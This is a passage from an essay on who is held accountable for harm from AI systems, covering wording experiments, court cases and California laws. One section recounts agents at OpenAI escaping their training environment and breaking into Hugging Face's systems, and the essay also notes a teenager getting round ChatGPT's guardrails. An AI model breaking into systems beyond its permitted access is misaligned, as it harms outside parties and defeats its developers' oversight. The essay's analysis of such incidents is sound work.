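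Experiments can test whether a change of wording changes whom people blame. On the evidence so far, the claim that talk of guardrails lets companies escape blame is plausible for particular speakers but unproven as a general rule.

### When the blame falls on the nearest person

Bender worries that no human being will take the blame, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

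One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the news coverage blamed the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had done most of the flying and then left the crew with a confusing emergency they had very little practice in handling.

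An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and did not charge Uber. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The driver was at fault, but a rule that assigns responsibility only for the nearest human decision would not hold Uber accountable for disabling the braking.

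"They are still making the decisions" can have the same effect. A hospital might install a chatbot, double each nurse's number of patients because the chatbot is supposed to save time, and tell the nurses to check everything it produces. If a nurse then misses a wrong dose, it is true that the nurse made the decision, but saying so places little of the blame on the hospital's managers. Some of the guardrails described earlier create the same risk. A person who must approve every payment an agent makes can stop a bad one, but by the two-hundredth approval of the day, that person is mainly there to take the blame for mistakes.

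Bender would presumably object to this use of her remark. She names companies and governments alongside people, and when discussing the environmental impact of chatbots with the Carnegie Council, she caught herself making it a problem for individual consumers. She preferred regulation that pushes the problem back onto corporations. Still, the conclusion that rules should bind "people and organisations" should be narrowed to those with enough power to have prevented the harm, and in a large organisation that is rarely the person at the keyboard.

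Applying this conclusion also requires deciding whom to hold accountable and under what rules. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, agrees with Bender that the main problem is the creators, not the technology. Sharma means the engineers, who either don't know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. Sharma proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products, as with doctors, and having the profession set standards and police itself. Elish's cases suggest that a company could let its licensed engineer take the blame for a release date set by the chief executive. Sharma's answer is to shift control over design from companies to engineers. A licence would then have to give engineers real power to refuse their employers' instructions, because otherwise it would only make it easier to identify whom to prosecute.

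Bender prefers to start from existing law. She told Gulan that "AI" isn't one thing, so it makes no sense to regulate "AI", and that lawmakers should look for rights that need strengthening, mainly in privacy, environmental protection and worker organising. Timnit Gebru, her co-author on the parrots paper, made a similar argument in an October 2026 interview. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, summarises Gebru as saying that AI companies ought to face liability under existing laws, and are instead making "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control the rules meant to constrain them.

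### The Hugging Face break-in, told twice

The events of summer 2026 are a good test of all this, because people told the story in two very different ways.

In the version of the story that treats the agents as the actors, swarms of them escaped from their training environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more dramatic account in a post, writing that three "secret AI civilizations" arose one after another at OpenAI over three months and that the last took over part of the company. Marcus (2026) quotes and attacks the post in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

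The story is less exciting when it is told in terms of the company's decisions. OpenAI trained a large number of agents and decided what tools they would have, what they could reach and how closely anyone would watch them. Its restrictions were inadequate, so the agents got into another company's systems without permission. OpenAI announced this in late July. Higgins (2026) tells it roughly this way in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that they followed a logical, if at first incoherent, path to an outside server.

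The version about escaping agents leaves out everyone who could have prevented the escape. Noah Smith, a computer scientist and the University of Washington's vice provost for AI, told UW News that the public had heard that the beast got out of the cage, but "we don't know enough about the ...". In Anthropic's own incidents, people chose what tools and access the model had and how to set up the experiment. Smith said the company's analysis had found that the alarming behaviour depended heavily on these conditions.

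The agent version may also suit the companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, wondered whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were just as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before its purchase by Nvidia. He had no proof of these motives, and he still found the behaviour concerning.

The version about OpenAI's decisions is also incomplete, because it omits that the agents did something surprising. In both versions, nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. Even the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and concluded that testing and containment must improve greatly. A badly configured ordinary program might have crashed or filled up a disk, but it would not have broken into another company's systems. An engineer trying to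 prevent the next break-in needs to know what the agents did and why, and can't learn that from a list of management failures.

The company version is clearly better, though, for deciding who should answer. OpenAI can explain what it did, change how it works and pay for damage, whereas nobody can usefully summon the agents to a hearing. Even Patel's account supports holding the company responsible, and Matthias's gap looks small here. If something of the kind really happened three times in three months, and the staff noticed the earlier episodes, the company could hardly call the last one unforeseeable. If they didn't notice, somebody should explain why the monitoring was so poor.

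Talk of rogue agents may not have made people forget OpenAI, since both versions named the company and researchers soon asked about its safeguards. The bigger problem was that outsiders lacked access to the evidence and had to rely on OpenAI to describe its own failure. That would still be true if everyone chose their verbs as carefully as Bender does.

The break-in also makes her claim that accountability is "relatively simple" somewhat harder to defend. American computer-crime law, for example, mainly targets people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and it doesn't easily fit a company whose agents did so when nobody had meant them to. In a negligence case, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and what reasonable care means for an experiment that hardly anyone had run before. The decisions that mattered, about training and access, were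 made months before any damage. Existing law can apply to those decisions, but it gives much less guidance on them than on libel or a wrong dose.

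## Whether wording changes who gets blamed

Bender's argument about guardrails assumes that wording can shift responsibility away from the people who build and use software. If so, people who read that an AI rejected an application should blame the bank less than people who read that the bank used a program to reject it. Several researchers have tested claims of this kind, including Bender on a related question, and the results so far support her assumption less than her writing suggests.

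### Wishful names

The worry dates back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name proved nothing, and McDermott thought the researcher would mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understood anything. He called these flattering names "wishful mnemonics". In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for.

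In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, take up McDermott's phrase. McDermott worried that researchers would overrate their programs. Bender and Inie add that humanlike wording keeps a system's developers from being held accountable for its output. This separate claim needs its own evidence, because a name can exaggerate what a program does without changing whom people blame when it fails.

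With Peter Zukerman, they sorted wording that makes software sound human in scientific texts, news articles and company blogs into eight categories, which Glessmer (2026) lists in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. Writers describe software as a thinker ("the model believes") or credit it with the products of thought, such as skills. They give it emotions ("struggles"), conversation ("answers"), agency ("helps") or a human job ("tutor"). They also give it personal names and pronouns, or use biological metaphors, such as saying a model "consumes" data.

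Calling a program intelligent may lead people to trust it too much, but the company can still appear in the sentence. Describing the program as the one acting matters most for blame, because it often leaves everyone else out of the sentence. Bender and Inie write that this wording "serves to obscure the actions and accountability of people building and using the systems".

They offer replacements in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), including these three:

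- "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".
- "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a model produces, becomes "undesirable output", because software doesn't perceive anything and so can't perceive things that aren't there.
- "AI agent" becomes "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly for its unpleasant acronym.

The ChatGPT example puts people back into the sentence, but they are the students. OpenAI is as absent as it was before.

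### Experiments that change the wording

Wording probably has some effect on blame. In an experiment by the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin in a restaurant. Some read that she "toppled the candle" and set fire to the tablecloth, and others that "the candle toppled". Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when she was the subject of the verb. Other researchers have since repeated the finding.

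Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, ran the closest test of the same idea for AI. They gave 122 students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the story, several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the model was presented as something the company had designed, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

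| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Respondents judged the company slightly more harshly when the wording made the AI the agent, the opposite of what Bender's argument predicts. The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread), so it could easily be due to chance.

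Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the wording had an effect. Because the ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, averages were a poor guide, so they fitted a statistical model that also included each student's experience with AI. In that model, students assigned less responsibility to the company when they read the agent wording (p = 0.036, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 times in 100). They also assigned more to the AI, but only if they had little experience with AI. The drop for the company was stronger among students with more experience, which is odd because if blame were moving from the company to the AI, both changes should be strongest in the same students. The result is delicate enough that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

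A much larger experiment found no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read a seven- or eight-page packet about either LLMs or recommendation systems (programs that suggest films or products). Half the packets used phrases like "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the others used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for mishaps such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

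In the LLM groups, the developer's average rank fell by 0.03 of a place after humanlike wording and by 0.04 after plain wording. Hou and colleagues summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the results for the three parties were 6.4 to 7.3 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a small but meaningful one, which counts as moderate evidence of no effect. For LLMs alone, the evidence was that strong only for the developer.

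Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether reading could change opinions in one session. Their opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing both fell sharply, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The check therefore doesn't show that reading can change these rankings. Every participant also saw the same descriptions of the mishaps, in which "the chatbot gives incorrect information". Hou and colleagues varied the background reading, whereas Bender usually objects to the sentence that reports the harm.

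In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Bender, measured trust by asking 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one with a humanlike description and one without. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the humanlike one, but there were exceptions. In the first round, for instance, 54% to 64% of people chose each of four products when its description made it sound as if it could think. The type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. Bender and Inie's 2026 essay still states without qualification that humanlike language "promotes misplaced trust", which is a stronger claim than their own data support.

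The clearest positive result comes from an older study of art, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The researchers told about 320 people how a computer-generated picture was made, describing the AI as either an artist's tool or an artist. The picture then either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. When the AI was described as an artist, participants gave it more responsibility and the human artist less, as Bender would expect. But they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Judging by the test statistics, each shift was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is modest but large enough to matter in a close case. Humanlike wording led participants to hold the maker more responsible, so a software company might have reason to avoid it.

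These experiments share a weakness that could hide the effect Bender describes. She objects to wording that leaves people out, but asking participants "How responsible is the company?" reminds them of the company. Both versions of the Dr. A.I. story also ended with families preparing to sue the company. A better test would ask an open question, such as what should happen next, and count how many people mentioned the company without prompting. A single session also can't show the effect of years of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, warns that humanlike language distorts responsibility, but also calls for more controlled and long-term research on its effects.

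### Where blame for a machine ends up

People blame software whether or not anyone's wording prompts them to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both of their cases, 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault. One participant's reasoning illustrates Bender's concern about corporate accountability. They gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted a business's data "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

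The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, each assigning 15% of the fault to the AI, but they reassigned that 15% differently.

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
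| Juror A, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that had put the system into use. Juror B raised everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C blamed the company less than before and the victim more than twice as much. In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. The figure falls to 27% if proportional increases like Juror B's aren't counted.

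So blaming the machine can cost the victim money, which makes Bender's concern practical. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, and they found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as humanlike. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, did find across three studies that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more. That finding does not establish whether a journalist's choice of verb is enough to make people see a mind in an AI.

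What the AI does in the story seems to affect blame more than how it is described. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people a story in which an AI hacked into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. These shifts are far larger than any produced by a change of wording, but a user who orders a theft has also behaved worse than one who doesn't. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story while keeping the AI as an actor. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause and the user to be less of one than before, while their view of the AI's role changed little.

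Working with an AI can also increase the blame on a person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people about mistakes in a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants held the human employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by between 7 and 14 points out of 100, even when they had to imagine being the employee. The researchers suggest this is because people see AI as having little freedom to act otherwise. The finding goes against the fear that software reduces the blame people receive. But it does little to ease Bender's concern about corporate accountability, because the extra blame falls on the employee and not the bank, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

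### How companies write about responsibility

Companies don't put much of the responsibility on software in their own writing either. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The paper was presented at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. The researchers searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept material the companies had written themselves. They then used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks at how texts establish who has authority and who has duties. Two of them developed a set of labels and tested it on samples, and one then labelled the whole collection.

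De and colleagues found that the companies present safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society. Google, for example, asks governments for specific guidance and lists prohibited uses that people must avoid. The companies do accept duties of their own, such as testing models before release, and Google writes in one document that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". But De and colleagues could not find a clear account of who would face the consequences when a system harmed somebody. Google also urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law, in case the wrong rules placed "unfair blame".

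This supports Bender's suspicion that corporate language blurs accountability, but the companies blur it in a different way, by spreading responsibility across many people and institutions. Replacing every humanlike verb in the 75 documents wouldn't make it any clearer who is accountable. The study depends on the researchers' interpretation, its collection stops in July 2025, and its search terms favoured documents in which a company presented itself as responsible. It also doesn't show whether readers blamed anyone less after reading the documents.

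xAI's apology for Grok's praise of Hitler, which came out under the chatbot's name that same month, is the most literal case of software standing in for a company. The text said "we", which can only have meant people at xAI, and apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". That phrase has victims in it but nobody who did anything. The code update that xAI blamed had been live for 16 hours. In the style Bender and Inie recommend, it might have read: "Our staff released a faulty update, and for 16 hours our chatbot published extremist posts."

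The wording probably didn't spare xAI much blame. Nyilasy and colleagues cite the episode as an example of people blaming AI, yet they write that the company "faced outrage". The wording did more harm to accountability. A chatbot's account is a convenient place to publish a statement that nobody has to sign, and the apology didn't say who had approved the update, what checks they had skipped or whether anyone's job had changed as a result.

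### Wording in laws and contracts

Bender's case is stronger for legal texts, because there it doesn't depend on how readers react. A law that says "the operator must test the system" gives the operator a duty, while one that says "the system must be safe" leaves a court to work out whose duty it is. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a May 2026 commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, applies this to current policy. Its main example is the phrase "AI makes a decision", which treats two events as one, a program producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it. The law usually needs to regulate the institution's choice.

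The commentary recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and keep "decide" for people and institutions. A rule could specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it, what data they trained it on and how close a match must be, rather than state that "AI verifies identity". Contracts benefit from the same precision, because a buyer who has specified the lighting and the acceptable error rate can complain about a failure more easily than one who asked for a system that can "see an apple".

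This is sensible drafting advice, though Brookings gives no example of a company escaping a penalty because a law used a humanlike verb. Brookings also notes that many American state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. It expects better wording to help only "at the margin", which seems about right.

### What rewording costs

Many people doubt that everyday wording misleads anyone. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, responded to the suggestion that people say AI is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. He pointed out that people talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and asked whether doing so really commits them to a view of what these things are. People who say their printer hates them still hold the manufacturer responsible when it fails.

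Agent language can also be useful. Petersen and Almor explain that some psychologists think people treat complicated things as agents because it helps to predict them. An administrator who reads "The agent is trying to free up disk space" can tell which files are at risk. A full account of the model's calculations would be more accurate but wouldn't help the administrator do that. The Brookings commentary acknowledges that "agent" is also an old technical term in AI research for a system that selects actions to score well on some measure.

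The replacements are also longer. "The agent deleted the archive" has five words. "The probabilistic, unverified software manipulator output a command that deleted the archive" has twelve, and still leaves out who was running the software. Bender and Inie admit that their versions can be clunky, but they think people benefit from stopping to consider what the technology actually does. That may be true for someone writing a law or buying a system for a hospital. But a reporter with 400 words will probably cut something else to fit the longer phrase, perhaps the supplier's name.

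Some of the replacements are also less precise. An invented court case, an insult and a working recipe for poison are all "undesirable output", but only the invented case is a hallucination, and the three need different remedies. "The students used ChatGPT" drops the claim that it helped them. Bender and Inie could answer that a careful writer should say how it helped, such as by raising the students' marks. That would be better than either version. "Unverified" may be false of a system that somebody has tested thoroughly.

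A more serious problem arises when software does something nobody asked for. Bender and Inie advise writers to give the agency to people or choose a less active verb. "OpenAI used agents to break into Hugging Face" follows the first option, but it accuses OpenAI's staff of a crime they don't seem to have intended. "Output from OpenAI's software resulted in access to Hugging Face" follows the second, but is so bland that a reader could miss the break-in. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" follows neither, but makes clear what happened and whose system did it.

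## Holding companies to account under the law

A court hearing a claim over harmful software must decide whether a person or company is liable, however the parties describe what the software did. Bender's proposals for regulation rely on judges and officials to apply the law to whoever chose to use the software. She also wants legislators to strengthen the law where it is weak.

### What Bender wants instead

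In October 2023 Bender gave evidence to two subcommittees of the US House Science Committee. In her statement, the *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), she asked members to talk about "automation" rather than AI, because doing so leads to better questions. Three of her questions concern the law: who is accountable for how the system works, what recourse the people it harms need, and which existing regulations cover the activity. A bank that automates its lending is still lending, so the rules against discrimination in lending still apply.

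Bender wrote in this testimony that computer programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility". She also called talk of malevolent thinking machines a deflection, because it locates the danger in the technology and not in people's choices. This comes close to stating the argument about guardrails, but she was criticizing talk of existential risk and didn't mention guardrails.

Bender asked Congress to make sure people always know when they are looking at synthetic text or images, and when automated pattern matching played a part in a decision about them. Developers would have to disclose their training data and how well their systems perform. She wanted it always to be clear which person or organisation is accountable for harm from an output, and she wanted the people affected to have some recourse, because automated systems repeat their mistakes on a large scale and can't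 use discretion. She also called for public funding for humanities and social science research on how automation affects people.

In the Gulan interview two years later, she added protection against synthetic media to the privacy, environmental and labour rights she wanted strengthened. She described cheap machine-made text as a spill into the information ecosystem that makes trustworthy sources harder to find and harder to trust. Regulators could support ways of checking that a recording or photograph is authentic. She rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, and said policymakers can use regulation to steer innovation towards technology that benefits people broadly.

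Bender's proposals go well beyond applying existing law. The part she called "relatively simple" covers only people who hand a decision to a chatbot. No general federal law required a company to reveal what it had trained a chatbot on, so the disclosure she wanted needed new legislation. She told Congress what developers should disclose, but not who would check the disclosures or what would happen to a company that refused.

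### What companies have argued in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, so Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

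In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate entity. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Stanger and Schneier write that Air Canada told the tribunal its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the decision presents this as Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

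Rivers applied the rule of negligent misrepresentation, which is much older than chatbots and covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relies. Bender recommends applying existing law in this way. The decision doesn't bind other courts, however. Air Canada paid, but as Rivers noted, it never explained why a customer should trust one page of its site over another.

Companies in later cases have mostly not blamed the software itself. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with the company's chatbots. Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that it offered a service and so was not subject to product liability law. Under that law, a maker can owe compensation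 for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she let the product claims go ahead as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

Conway decided only that Garcia could proceed, and no jury decided whether the company was at fault. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the parties settled and that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, hoping to find a buyer. A settlement can compensate a family, but it means the company doesn't have to explain its decisions to a jury in public.

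In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI pleaded that a sixteen-year-old had circumvented ChatGPT's guardrails. His parents allege a defective design, a failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say the company had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

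In product liability cases, misuse is generally a defence only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. If OpenAI knew teenagers were getting round its safeguards with a simple pretext, that defence would be weak.

A verdict may be years away. In January 2026, a judge coordinated 13 such lawsuits, including the Raines', so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

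State governments have used the companies' own safety claims against them. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it told the public its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent, which is close to what OpenAI itself pleaded about the Raines' son. Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. In another case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it produced a schedule for reducing her medication.

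So far, blaming the software has not protected companies in court. Air Canada lost its case, and in May 2026 a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. Google had argued that nobody should trust such a summary without checking it. These rulings are early or minor, but they suggest that Bender is right about existing law and perhaps too worried about judges being misled by talk of intelligent machines.

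Court cases are a biased sample, though, since they depend on somebody knowing that a program was involved and whom to sue. If a program filters out someone's job application, that person may know neither, which is a good reason for the disclosure Bender asked Congress for.

### Two Californian laws

California has written part of Bender's argument into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, if an AI storage agent deletes a customer's archive, neither its developer nor the business that ran it can avoid liability by showing that the agent acted on its own.

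AB 316 still expressly lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anybody could have foreseen it, and whether someone else shares the fault. A careful company facing a freak accident can therefore argue that it was unforeseeable, so much of the responsibility gap remains. The law also doesn't specify how a judge should divide the blame between the developer and the business. Since few companies had tried the defence it bans, its main effect may be to stop them from trying it as agents become more common.

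SB 53, which took effect the same day, matters more for the argument about guardrails. It covers developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

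SB 53 is the best counterexample to the claim that guardrails dilute accountability, because it gives OpenAI an enforceable duty that the company would not otherwise have had. OpenAI could once break the promises in its Preparedness Framework and face only some bad publicity. If it now released a model without the protections that the framework requires, California's attorney general could take it to court, and the company's own framework would be the main evidence.

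This duty is limited. Each company writes its own framework, and because the law penalizes broken promises, a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the full duties, and only the attorney general can seek it. SB 53 also does nothing for the people Bender worries about most, such as workers whose bosses replace them with chatbots, because losing a job this way doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

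### Liability, regulation or both

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru called in an interview for liability under existing laws. Goodman summarises her as saying that technology leaders market faulty systems as all-powerful while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation".

The law professor Zephyr Teachout had just made a fuller case for liability in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that the threat of lawsuits deters companies from building dangerous products every day, partly because investors avoid firms that might have to pay large damages. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. State attorneys general and private citizens can still sue a company that has captured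 a federal regulator. She accused AI companies of trying to replace this system with a regulator of their own, freedom from state laws and permission to coordinate with competitors.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wants AI companies to be liable, but he wants regulation as well. Marcus (2026) points out in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that commercial aviation has and needs both. He was answering two investors, Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, and wrote before Gebru's interview. He had made the same case to the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley suggested simply letting anyone harmed by AI sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that it isn't clear which law applies to some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress. By September 2026, Marcus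 writes, Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

Most of these people's positions are closer than they sound. Teachout wants new safety laws in addition to existing ones, and Bender asks for new duties in her testimony. They disagree more sharply about a special regulator for AI. Teachout thinks the companies would find one easy to control, and Hawley raised the same worry in 2023. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency. They say the government is relying on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they compare this to software that programmers keep patching instead of rebuilding. Their proposal is a direct challenge to Bender's advice. Regulatory capture is a real danger, but courts mostly wait for someone to bring a case, and somebody has to inspect dangerous experiments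 before they go wrong.

Old laws can also get in the way of caution. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Teachout answers that companies can share safety information without colluding. That may be true, but agreeing to delay a dangerous model goes further than sharing information.

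Elsewhere, existing law has gaps. Computer-crime statutes, for example, don't cover a break-in that nobody intended. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new corporate offence for such cases. He cites an outside investigation that found around 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. His proposal is in the spirit of Bender's argument because it would punish the company for failing to prevent the harm, but no existing regulation provides for this.

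### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

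The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are central to SB 53. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". A spokesperson defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

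The technology journalist Brian Merchant called it a bad joke. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), he argues that it would allow AI models to carry the risk of killing dozens of people without penalty, and presumably protect Anthropic from liability. The reported terms don't quite support that. They limit when the government may block a model, and someone harmed by a smaller accident could presumably still sue. But his point that none of the summer's break-ins would have met the threshold for government action is much harder to answer.

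The thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a company must plan for. The draft instead uses them to determine when the government may step in, so a high threshold protects the company. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. For example, the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June would probably have had to go through a court first. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill whose sponsors include Jay Obernolte, one of the chairmen at Bender's 2023 hearing.

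The episode gives some support to Bender's suspicion of guardrails that companies design. But the problem here is a legal guardrail with a weak enforcer, and the guardrail's wording names people and institutions throughout.

### Where liability runs out

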